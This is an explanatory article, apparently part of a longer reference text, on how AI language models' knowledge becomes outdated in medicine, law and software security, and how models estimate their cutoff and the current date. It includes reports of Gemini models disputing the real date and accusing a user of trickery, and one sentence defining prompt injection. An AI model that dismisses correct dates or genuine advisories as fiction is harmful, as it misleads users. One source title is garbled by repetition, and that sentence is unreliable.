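# How AI Models Should Signal That Their Knowledge May Be Out of Date

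## How expert knowledge changes after a model is trained

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the likely next fragment of text. People ask chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which antibiotic a child should take, how much notice a landlord must give, or whether a piece of software is safe to install. Their answers are based largely on text the developer collected up to some date. The model stays the same after that date, even as doctors, legislatures, courts and software maintainers keep changing the right answers.

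### From training to an answer

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until its predictions fit a huge collection of web pages, books, papers and code. This process does not sort facts by date. The collection can include both a medical review from 2011 and the 2019 review that replaced it, and the older one is often mentioned more. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, searched the open training corpus of a model called OLMo 2 for the titles of 16,501 medical reviews. The average number of hits per title fell almost steadily with the year of publication, because older reviews have had longer to spread across the web. A model can therefore give outdated advice even when its training text contains the replacement.

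The training cutoff is the date the developer gives as the end of the model's training text. The effective cutoff, after which a model's measured knowledge of a subject falls away, often comes earlier. Developers usually spend months on further training and testing before they release the model. Anthropic gave January 2025 as the cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4 and released it in May 2025, so the cutoff was four months old at release and sixteen months old a year later. The gap between the cutoff and the day of the answer grows for as long as the model stays in use. To close it, developers usually release a new model instead of training the old one on new text, because that training can damage what the model learned before, as *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) explains.

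The other remedy is retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and gives the model the documents it finds along with the question. The model then uses both to write its answer. This helps when the search happens and finds the current document. Pęzik and colleagues point out that a model with a search tool may still fail to recognise that a question depends on the date, or may get incomplete results. This dependence is obvious in a question about yesterday's election result, but not in one about how much lead in a worker's blood is too much, even though regulators revise that limit.

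### Stale, invented, disputed or unsure

A stale claim was once correct but has since been replaced, narrowed or withdrawn. In 2011, reviewers at Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, concluded that large, better-designed trials were needed to determine whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, they had enough evidence to say that the drugs may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small and comes with an increase in resistant bacteria. A model that tells a parent today that nobody knows whether the treatment works is repeating the 2011 conclusion.

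An invented claim, unlike a stale one, was never correct. If a model's training text ends in 2023 and a user asks who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024, any name the model supplies is a fabrication or a lucky guess. Pęzik and colleagues asked each of a large set of models 1,713 questions about news events and told them to write "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of the questions about events after September 2023, when its measured knowledge dropped, and its mean score on those questions was 0.19 out of 2. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after its own final drop, in December 2024. Models can evidently be trained to abstain, meaning to decline to answer or say they don't know, on most questions about events missing from their training data. Abstention is a weaker defence against stale claims,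 because the model has a well-sourced answer to give.

With a disputed claim, competent authorities disagree today. *Quality-recommendation paradox in adult hypothyroidism guidelines*, a *Quality-recommendation paradox in adult hypothyroidism guidelines*

 appraisal published in 2026, treats six questions as the most contested in the field, among them whether to add a second thyroid hormone, liothyronine, to the standard levothyroxine. A model that gives only one side of that question has left something out, but no newer document would settle it. Guideline bodies often disagree even when they cite the same trials, as McAlister, van Diepen and colleagues (2007), in *How Evidence-Based Are the Recommendations in Evidence-Based Guidelines?*, observe. Two conflicting guidelines are therefore poor proof that either has expired.

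Sometimes a fact is settled, but the model has learned too little about it. John Legend sang "Free" with the Ukrainian singer Mika Newton at the 2022 Grammy Awards. That fact won't change, but it may have appeared too rarely in a small model's training data for the model to recall it. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 0.36 out of 2 on events from its training period. A warning that the model's knowledge may be out of date would mislead readers here, because they would look for an update that does not exist.

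It can be harder to tell whether a real error comes from outdated knowledge. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers calls for intervention. The model relied on higher American thresholds and expressed no doubt. The European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's measured knowledge ends in October 2023. The researchers present the error as outdated knowledge, which is partly right. But the European limit did not change the American thresholds, so the model also erred by not specifying whose rule it was using.

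### Confidence that does not age

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, a well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. A model hedges when it expresses doubt with wording such as "probably" or "as far as I know". Its hedges should reflect its calibrated confidence rather than verbal habit.

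Temporal calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy as its knowledge ages. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, and 900 of them are right on the day of its cutoff. Two years later, new guidelines, statutes and advisories have made 90 of those 900 answers wrong. Accuracy has fallen to 81%, but the model still reports 90% confidence because its parameters have not changed. The size of this error depends on how much of the subject has changed since the cutoff.

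### Medicine: new editions and living guidelines

A model can state the current recommendation in a clinical guideline correctly and still be behind the evidence, because new trials appear between editions of the guideline. Professional bodies draw up these recommendations from the evidence, often using systematic reviews, which gather and appraise the trials on one question. In their 2026 guideline on constipation, the European Society for Paediatric Gastroenterology, Hepatology and Nutrition and its North American counterpart call for an update to be commissioned within three years so that a new edition can appear within five. *Closing the Guideline Gap* (Reddy, Danford and colleagues, 2026) reports a median lag of two years between a pivotal trial and its appearance in guidelines for acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks.

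Some bodies now keep "living" guidelines. Australia's Stroke Foundation, for example, searched the literature every month and revised single recommendations as evidence came in (Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues, 2024, *Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?*). This is better for doctors, but when one recommendation among 300 changes, there may be no new edition number to signal the change.

In *Validity of the agency for healthcare research and quality clinical practice guidelines*, Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001) assessed 17 American clinical guidelines by surveying the panels behind them and searching for newer evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and one was undecided. Ninety percent were still valid after 3.6 years, but only about half were after 5.8 years. If they had expired at a steady rate that left half valid at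 5.8 years, about a third would have expired by 3.6 years. In this small sample, guidelines stayed valid for a few years and then went out of date quickly.

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) tracked 100 systematic reviews for signals that they needed updating, such as a result that gained or lost statistical significance, an effect that changed in size by at least half, or new information about harm. The median time to a signal was 5.5 years. Within two years, 23% of the reviews had a signal, which is close to what a steady rate would produce, but 7% already had one by the day of publication. Reviewers stop searching well before they publish, so a document's publication date makes the evidence look more recent than it is. Reviews of cardiovascular topics reached a signal at 2.7 times the rate of the others.

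That last figure is a difference in volatility, meaning how often the correct answer to a given kind of question changes. The pandemic produced an extreme case. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) tracked 1,182 recommendations from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). The median COVID-19 recommendation lasted 739 days and the median drug recommendation 335, whereas an earlier analysis found that NICE's ordinary guidelines had a median life of 60 months. These numbers overstate how often the advice itself changed, because the study counted repaired hyperlinks as minor updates, and withdrawals and mergers into other guidelines as major ones. The upper quartiles of most categories also fall between 775 and 795 days, which looks more like whole guidelines ending together than like recommendations expiring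 one by one.

New evidence often doesn't change expert advice, so the number of recent papers is a weak guide to whether an answer is out of date. In *How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated?*, Turner, McDonald and colleagues (2022) examined 44 topics in the Australian stroke guidelines. Forty had gained new studies since 2017, but only 16 had new or changed recommendations by the time of publication. Spasticity had 41 added studies and no change in recommendations, while patent foramen ovale, a small opening between the upper chambers of the heart, had five and a changed recommendation.

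Vladika and colleagues found that 512 of the 1,535 questions Cochrane had reviewed more than once changed verdict, most commonly from insufficient evidence to a clear yes or no. A third is a high share, but it covers only questions that somebody thought worth revisiting. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* reports that 63.3% of treatment reviews had no update, and that the median wait for the rest was 57.3 months. Cochrane's teams never updated 13 of the 25 reviews covered in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, even though these were labelled "living". An old review that has not been updated may still be right, but it's also possible that nobody has checked.

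After two years, the share of medical claims that are out of date could be under a tenth for an ordinary guideline and more than half for drug advice in a new epidemic. After ten years, advice can be clearly outdated even in a field that changes slowly. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) compares two recommendations on choosing lenses for cataract surgery, one a decade old and the other a new version that experts prepared with AI help. Agreement was 13.3% for the old recommendation and 66.7% for the new one.

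### Law: fixed dates and sudden rulings

A legislature usually decides when a change to a statute takes effect. The old wording often still governs earlier events, so each version of a section has a validity period, the dates between which it applies. A question about a contract signed in 2019 may need the 2019 text instead of the newest version.

Courts give less notice of changes. On June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine under which judges deferred to federal agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. The wording of those statutes stayed the same, but a model trained before the ruling would have given bad advice about how a court would read them, even if it had learned the text correctly.

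Measurements of legal change are mostly counts of amendments. According to figures in the Law Gazette, new laws in the United Kingdom made 25,708 changes to existing legislation in 2011, down from a peak of 34,681 in 2005. There were 1,727 new laws in 2011, or about one for every fifteen changes. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Tax Reform* counts more than 5,900 changes that the US Congress made to the tax code in roughly the 15 years after 2001, an average of more than one a day.

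These figures are old, and they don't show what share of the law changed. A tax code that changes daily still contains sections that Congress has left alone for decades, and some amendments only correct a cross-reference. More useful data come from Thailand. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test set of Thai legal questions, compares the law cited in court decisions with current law. Most decisions cite provisions that have since changed, and only Supreme Court decisions from the 2020s match the current text more than 80% of the time. Of the enactments counted in the paper, 567 (55%) amended or repealed existing statutes. A model that learns law from judgments therefore learns from text that quotes many superseded provisions, whatever its training cutoff.

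### Software security: unsafe overnight

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit. A reported vulnerability normally receives an identifier in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) and a severity score from 0 to 10, where 9 or more is critical. An advisory then lists the affected versions and, if a fix exists, the version that contains it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) collects new entries in weekly bulletins. CISA's *Vulnerability Summary for the Week of November 10, 2025* (2025) notes that some entries may not have a score yet.

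Sensible advice about software can become dangerous even if the software doesn't change, because someone may disclose a flaw that was there all along. In December 2021 the maintainers of Log4j, a logging component in many Java programs, released version 2.15.0 to close a critical hole. That repair was incomplete, so they had to release 2.16.0 less than a week later, and the advice to install 2.15.0 became outdated.

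The number of such notices has risen steeply. The Stack reported a record 48,185 published CVEs for 2025, about 20% more than in 2024 according to *2025 brought another record number of vulnerabilities*, from the Estonian state authority RIA. The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to about 106,000 for January to November 2026, two and a half times the total for the same months of 2025. November alone had 17,223, about 574 a day, and nearly 8,000 of them were of high or critical severity.

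Part of the rise comes from changes in record-keeping. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) traces much of the early growth to two organisations that assign CVE numbers. One of them, GitHub, went from 785 entries in the first four months of 2025 to 4,313 in the same months of 2026, partly because it was assigning numbers to advisories it had already published. The increase at the two organisations equals almost the entire net rise in Epoch AI's totals for those four months. The steepest increase came later, from about 5,600 entries in April to 17,000 in October. It followed the April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic said in May that the model had helped identify more than ten thousand serious bugs, some still unpublished. A model with a cutoff in early 2026 has missed most of the year's advisories.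 How much that matters to a user depends on the software they run, since the total covers everything from obscure plug-ins to the Linux kernel.

### What a warning has to let the reader do

A staleness signal is anything in an answer that indicates a claim may be out of date, such as a date, a hedge or advice to check. It helps the reader decide whether to check and, if so, what to check. Whether to check depends on how serious a mistake would be and how likely the claim is to have changed, which depends on the subject and the time since the model was trained. A standing notice that the model's information may be out of date doesn't help the reader decide whether to check, because it is the same for the Grammy performance and the blood lead limit.

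For the second decision, the reader needs to know which claim may be out of date, the date for which it holds (its as-of date) and where to check it. In the lead case, one sentence would have been enough: "This is the American workplace threshold as of October 2023, so look up the current limit from the regulator in your country." A safety officer in Poland would see that the threshold was for the wrong country and the wrong date. If the answer had only advised consulting up-to-date sources, the officer would first have had to work out which statement was out of date.

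## Where a model's knowledge ends and what date it assumes

A safety officer who reads "as of October 2023" can work out how old the threshold is because the officer knows today's date. A model has to do the same subtraction, using the date its knowledge ends and the date of the question, before it can decide whether to warn anyone. It doesn't reliably have either date, because web pages don't record when a developer will stop collecting text, and training doesn't supply the date of a later question.

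### Measuring where knowledge ends

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the effective cutoff in *Dated Data*. They defined it separately for each source, as the date of the version that best fits the model's predictions. They measured fit with perplexity, the inverse of the average (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to each successive fragment of a text. If a model gives every fragment a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8. Familiar text has a lower perplexity.

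The researchers took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages and downloaded a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the opening of each version and averaged the values by month, leaving out the most extreme 5%. The month with the lowest perplexity was the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Models trained on a collection called the Pile had an estimated knowledge cutoff of March 2020, the same month as the Pile's Wikipedia copy. The training data for RedPajama, a later model, included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from versions from before 2023.

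Much of that old text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A crawl from 2023 also collects pages that have not changed in years, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers' filters for removing duplicates missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. The Pile's effective cutoff matched its stated date because its developers had deliberately included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. In a model trained on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp minimum disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

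The perplexity test needs a model's internal probabilities, so it works only on open models. Pęzik and colleagues instead use their news questions, about seven per week from 2021 to 2025. A second model scores each answer against a reference answer, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators. An algorithm then orders the scores by event date and looks for dates when the average shifts. It counts an extra shift only if the improvement in fit outweighs a penalty, so a single bad week does not count as a cutoff.

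The algorithm found two breaks for Claude Sonnet 4. The model averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. It declined 29% of the questions in the first period and 47% in the second. The stated cutoff of January 2025 fits the second break, but the model's knowledge is patchier for almost two years before it.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may correspond to separate phases of training. But among the 35 models they tested, twelve models from nine developers have their first break in the same month, February 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have all ended a training phase at the same time. A change in the web text they all collect, or in the difficulty of the questions, would better explain the shared date.

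Asking a model for its cutoff is a poor substitute for measuring it, as the results for five of these models show:

| Model | Cutoff the developer states | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Breaks in measured knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
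| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

GPT-OSS-120B gives a knowledge cutoff two years earlier than the measured one. It may be repeating GPT-3.5's cutoff, which appears in many chatbot transcripts on the web.

A model can also score low because it refuses to answer, even when it knows the answer. GPT-4o declined 99% of the questions about events after its October 2023 break. If a developer trains a model to decline questions about anything after its official cutoff, these questions cannot show whether the model had learned the answers.

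### Why the last months are thin

People keep writing about an event for years. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues counted phrases such as "In 2015" in the training text of OLMo 2, whose cutoff is December 2023. The most common year was 2008 in the main web collection and 2010 in the smaller, more selective collection that the developers added in a second stage. When collection stops, the text contains only the first reports of events from the final month, because the commentary, textbook chapters and forum answers about them haven't been written yet.

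The same researchers asked two small OLMo 2 models for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host of the Winter Olympics or the British prime minister. They first tested the models right after pretraining, the long initial phase of training on general text. The models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff for only 4% of the prompts. For 81%, they gave a real answer that was already out of date at the cutoff. Naming PyeongChang (2018) instead of Beijing (2022) would be an error of this kind.

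Larger models probably do better on questions about Olympic hosts, but specialised knowledge has the same weakness. Accuracy on medical guidelines declines gradually instead of dropping at one date, and models often recommend software library versions older than the latest ones available at their cutoff.

### Stated cutoffs that are too early

A model may also have learned about events after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish the date to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The date may cover only the pretraining text and not the user ratings that developers collect afterwards, which can mention newer events. GPT-3.5 Turbo's second break came seven months after its stated cutoff.

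Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. They then told it in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's question, that its cutoff was November 2023, and it gave the correct date, November 15, and the city. Officials had announced the meeting on November 8, after the model's official cutoff in October. The researchers caution that in October newspapers were already discussing a visit, so the model could have guessed the day. If it didn't guess, some of its refusals to answer questions about events after its cutoff come from training to decline.

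Placing a model's cutoff too early usually causes an unnecessary check, which does less harm than a missed one. But it can also lead the model to deny a recent change it has learned about and give the older rule instead.

The release date is a firmer limit, though developers can add newer facts through the system prompt. Anthropic reportedly used one to tell Claude about Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. A model with that prompt can name the president but may have no information about any guideline issued that winter.

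Anthropic now publishes two dates for each model, a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff". Its *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 for both, and the model was released on September 1, 2026. Anthropic gives the same month for its current models, including Fable 5.2. Users could infer from a gap between the two dates that recent coverage is thin, but these models have no gap. Using one date for every subject also hides the differences between sources that Cheng and colleagues measured.

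### The year a model assumes

A model has no clock, so unless its prompt includes a date, it can only infer one from patterns in its training text. Van Adrichem and colleagues used two tests to find out what year models infer.

The first test uses verb tense. The researchers give a model the words "In 1960 there" and compare the probabilities it assigns to the next word. "Was" and "were" count as past, while "is", "are" and "will" count as present or future. For 1960, the past forms are much more likely. They repeat this for each year from 1950 to 2050. The model's current year, judged by tense, is the first one for which the present and future forms are together more likely than the past forms.

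Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, that year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. When the prompt also included a month, the average error was 0.75 years, and one model that was off by five years accounted for more than half of that. The perplexity test on Wikipedia was off by an average of 2.71 years.

That comparison is a little unfair because Cheng and colleagues designed the perplexity test to measure the age of a model's Wikipedia text, not to recover the developer's date. Both results can be right, since a model can write as though it were 2024 and still repeat facts that are several years older. The larger OLMo 2 model in the study, with 7 billion parameters, treats 2024 as the present, but the Wikipedia versions it predicts best date from September 2018.

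The year implied by a model's choice of tense closely follows the year implied by its training text. The researchers counted how often each tense came after "In [year] there" in samples of that text. The counts implied 2020 for the first stage of OLMo 2's pretraining and 2024 for the second. The years implied by the two models also rose between the stages, from 2021 and 2022 to 2023 and 2024.

The second test uses ten direct prompts for the year, such as "As of today, what is the year?" After pretraining, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Its developers then fine-tuned it, training it further on a smaller set of questions and instructions with good responses. After that, it answered 2023 every time.

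To find out where 2023 came from, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning without the examples that contained a number of 1000 or more. The new model answered 2021, again without variation. Fine-tuning had evidently taught the model to give the same year every time, and the dates in the examples had helped determine which year.

After fine-tuning, both tests give a year within about one year of the end of the training data. This is a poor default for judging staleness, because a model that takes its cutoff for today's date calculates a gap of zero, and nothing it has learned appears old.

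### What a date in the prompt changes

One remedy is to put today's date in the system prompt, as Meta did with its Llama 3 models. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with every year from 1900 to 2250, using a smaller OLMo 2 model that they had fine-tuned to use the year in its system prompt. The year the model stated matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched in only 1.7% and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Without the fine-tuning, the stated year matched in 50.7% of cases.

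Larger models did not solve the problem consistently. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time and got the tense right for 53.3% of the years, the best result in the study. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B also stated the right year every time but got the tense right for only 1.1% of the years. Google's Gemma 3 27B stated the right year 29.6% of the time and got the tense right for 25.6% of the years.

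The researchers also tried to change the year that the small OLMo 2 model assumes. In one experiment, they shifted every year in the fine-tuning examples by a fixed amount, producing eight models with target years between 1988 and 2223. All eight stated a year within one year of their target. The year implied by the model's verb tense matched the target exactly in only one model, whose target was 2029, and came within three years in two others.

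They then tried weight editing, which alters selected parameters to replace an association without retraining the whole model. An edit aimed at the stated year hit all eight targets and left the tense-implied year between 2020 and 2023. An edit aimed at the tense came within six years of every target, but the model went on stating 2022 or 2023. The results for two of the targets show the split:

| Method | Stated year, target 2008 | Tense-implied year, target 2008 | Stated year, target 2041 | Tense-implied year, target 2041 |
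|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | 2008 | 2020 | 2041 | 2024 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 2008 | 2020 | 2041 | 2040 |
| Edit aimed at the stated year | 2008 | 2022 | 2041 | 2020 |
| Edit aimed at the tense | 2023 | 2005 | 2023 | 2041 |

The two years seem to depend on different mechanisms. When the researchers copied one narrow component of the larger OLMo 2 model's internal activity from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the verb tense changed to match. They found no comparable component for the direct question, where the words and network layers that the answer depended on varied with the phrasing.

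Including the date in the prompt is still useful, because a model that has today's date and its stated cutoff can calculate the gap. The stated-year results suggest that at least some models will use the date they are given when a question calls for it. But a question about which antibiotic a child should take doesn't mention the date, and the model may not calculate the gap unprompted. If it doesn't, it may well write "the current guideline recommends" out of habit, referring to the guideline that was current when its training text was written. This last step is an inference, because the study tested tenses, not medical advice.

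The 1.7% figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is in ordinary use, because few people need a model to write as if it were 1900 or 2250. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, six years after the cutoff, the year implied by the model's verb tenses was also 2029. This is only one target year, but a six-year gap is closer to what users encounter in practice.

A model can also subtract correctly but misjudge the age of its knowledge because it counts from the wrong cutoff date. Claude Sonnet 4's scores first dropped in February 2023, but its stated cutoff is January 2025. In May 2026, its knowledge would be 39 months old counting from the first date and 16 months old counting from the second. Neither figure is right for every claim, because the model learned about many events between the two dates.

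### Models that dispute the date

A model given the correct date sometimes treats it as false. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on November 18, 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). The model generated replies that denied the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery. Its training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Its replies acknowledged the correct year only once it had access to live information.

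Two months earlier, the programmer Simon Willison had asked Google's image model Nano Banana for the main events of December 2024. It replied that the date was in the future, although Google's documentation gave the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2025, six months after those events.

A model can still misjudge the current date when its system prompt gives an official-looking one. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a forum post from November 2025, describes using Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent AI news. The system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025. In the summary of its reasoning that Google shows to users, the model took this for a future date and decided to treat the newsletter as fiction, partly because it thought GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, was not a real model.

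Models can disbelieve search results too. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from about February 2026, the author asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model found news reports from 2026 and described them in its reasoning as "alternate reality or satire", but still gave the correct name. The author found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but first spent a lot of time on the theory that the present was hypothetical.

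One reader of that post wondered whether the suspicion was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides false instructions or claims in text that the model will read. This is only a guess, but a model that accepted any date or any surprising document would be easy to fool. The accounts come from individual users of one company's models, so they don't show how common the problem is. In the search cases, the suspicion mostly caused delay. It would do more harm if it led a model to dismiss a genuine security advisory as fiction and go back to the version number it had learned in training.

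Google's suggested instructions for Gemini 3 Flash, which Tabbit reproduces, include both missing dates. One line reads "Remember it is 2026 this year", and another gives the knowledge cutoff as January 2025. The application that runs the model has to fill in the year.

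## Clinical guidelines: what models do when advice has been revised

Giving a model today's date does not help if it has learned an old recommendation more thoroughly than its replacement. Medicine is a good field in which to look for this problem because guideline bodies date each edition, so researchers can compare a model's answer with both the old and new advice.

### Verdicts that changed

Vladika and colleagues asked eight models, released between August 2023 and January 2025, the 512 Cochrane questions whose verdict had changed. One question asks whether probiotics protect very premature babies from necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. The models had no documents to consult and had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", with a short explanation. The share of answers that matched the previous verdict instead of the latest one ranged from 32.0%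 for OLMo 2 to 40.6% for DeepSeek-V3.

Matching the previous verdict doesn't necessarily mean that a model's knowledge is outdated. A model that picked one of the three labels at random would match it a third of the time. One that always answered "not enough information" would match it 46% of the time, because that was the previous verdict for 237 of the 512 questions.

The models' scores against the latest verdicts were also close to what guessing would produce. The eight models had F1 scores between 26.0 and 35.3 out of 100, and random answers would score about 33. F1 combines how often a label is right when the model uses it with how often the model uses the label when it applies. The models evidently could not give the current verdict reliably, but the labels alone are weak evidence that they were repeating the old one.

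The models' explanations are better evidence. On the probiotics question, Mistral 24B answered "supported" and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. That review had called for a change in practice, but its 2023 replacement rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and asked for more large trials. The researchers read many answers and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong label.

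A parent who saw the year 2014 could at least have looked for a newer review, but GPT-4o rarely gave readers enough detail to do so. The word "Cochrane" appeared in only 2 of its 16,501 answers to the full question set, compared with 901 of DeepSeek-V3's. "Studies" appeared in 13,493 of GPT-4o's answers, but those answers usually didn't identify the studies.

### Whether a later cutoff is enough

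If models repeat old advice only because their training stopped too early, newer models should not repeat it. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* attempts to isolate the effect of the training cutoff using two versions of the COVID-19 treatment guidelines from the Infectious Diseases Society of America, dated August 25, 2021 and June 26, 2023. The researchers generated 363 multiple-choice questions from the differences between the two versions and gave every model the same questions and instructions.

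GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose training data ended before June 2023, did much worse than the models with later cutoffs. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B all scored above 90%. A June 2026 version of the study, *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?*, reports the same results and concludes that fresh data alone improves medical reasoning.

The comparison does not quite show that training cutoff alone explains the difference. The three models with later cutoffs are also more capable generally, and Llama 3.3 70B has more than five times as many parameters as Llama 2 13B. A cleaner test would compare two models of the same size and design with different training cutoffs. The result for GPT-4o is still informative because its cutoff, October 2023, is only four months after the newer guideline, and training text usually contains little recent material. However, COVID-19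 treatment was an unusually busy subject, and the society numbered the two versions 5 and 11, so much of the advice in version 11 had probably been in circulation for months.

Across medicine, the cutoff matters less. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test, TempoMed-Bench, from real guideline revisions. They searched PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers, for successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic. Language models then extracted the changes, checked them and wrote 721 exam-style questions. Each question describes a clinical situation and names a guideline and its year. The options are the advice in that guideline, the advice in an earlier edition, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

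For all the models, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. Vladika and colleagues found a similar decline in their full question set, where the average score for every year after 2016 was lower than for any year before. Their models' training data ran to about 2023, so a cutoff cannot explain a decline that began seven years earlier. Guan and colleagues suggest that models do better on older guidelines because these have had more time to gather citations, which would fit the counts of Cochrane titles in OLMo 2's training text.

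Models can show no drop at the cutoff without knowing the guidelines published after it, because they can often work out the newer option from trials they have learned about, or from which answer sounds most up to date. Each guideline year also has only about 40 questions on average, so a modest drop could be hard to see. Because of the slope, a model that warns only about developments after its cutoff will miss many errors about guidelines that were already two or three years old when its training ended.

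### Choosing between two editions

The options in TempoMed-Bench separate outdated answers from other errors, which the three Cochrane labels could not do. These are the results for seven of the 14 models, as percentages of answers:

| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Other wrong option | "I don't know" | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
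| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 | 9.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 24.4 | 0.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 60.1 | 25.0 | 14.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.3 | 15.9 | 6.2 | 31.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |

GPT-5 chose the outdated advice about ten times as often as each of the other wrong options. Most of its errors are therefore real but outdated medical advice, which a reader will find harder to spot than invented advice. OpenAI has since released several successors to GPT-5, so its current models may well choose outdated advice less often.

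In this test, a model can signal that its knowledge may be out of date only by answering "I don't know." GPT-4o gave less than half as many outdated answers as GPT-4.1, but it gave 2.8 fewer correct answers for each outdated answer it avoided. If GPT-4.1 had abstained at random, it would have lost 4.2 correct answers for each outdated answer avoided. This suggests that GPT-4o's abstentions were only somewhat better targeted at outdated answers than random abstentions would be, though a comparison between two different models is limited evidence.

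Ranking models by accuracy also penalises caution. The 4B version of MedGemma, Google's family of medical models, scores six points higher in the table than the larger 27B version because it almost never abstains. Of the questions each model answered, however, the 27B version got 71% right and the 4B version 60%.

Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question to that of the earlier guideline, which made the outdated option the correct one. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level. A doctor reviewing a treatment decision from 2019 needs the 2019 advice, and these models mostly could not supply it. The researchers suspect that training makes models forget older guidance, but this is hard to reconcile with how often the models chose the older advice when it was wrong. A simpler explanation is that the models had learned both recommendations but only weakly associated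 each with its year.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. The researchers took revisions with exactly one older and one newer guideline and turned each version into a statement. They then asked models whether they agreed with each statement under the latest guideline as of each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that has learned when the advice changed should switch its answers in that year. GPT-5 did so for 3.6% of the revisions and gave an irregular pattern of answers for 78.2%. GPT-4.1 switched correctly for 1.8%, and three smaller models never did.

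This standard is strict, because a few stray answers among the 54 for each revision could break the pattern. The scoring also requires agreement with the old statement in years before the old guideline existed. The percentages correspond to 55 revisions, so GPT-5 was right about two of them. The result still matters for warnings, because a model that cannot date a change may give sound advice with the wrong as-of date.

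### Rejecting the old version

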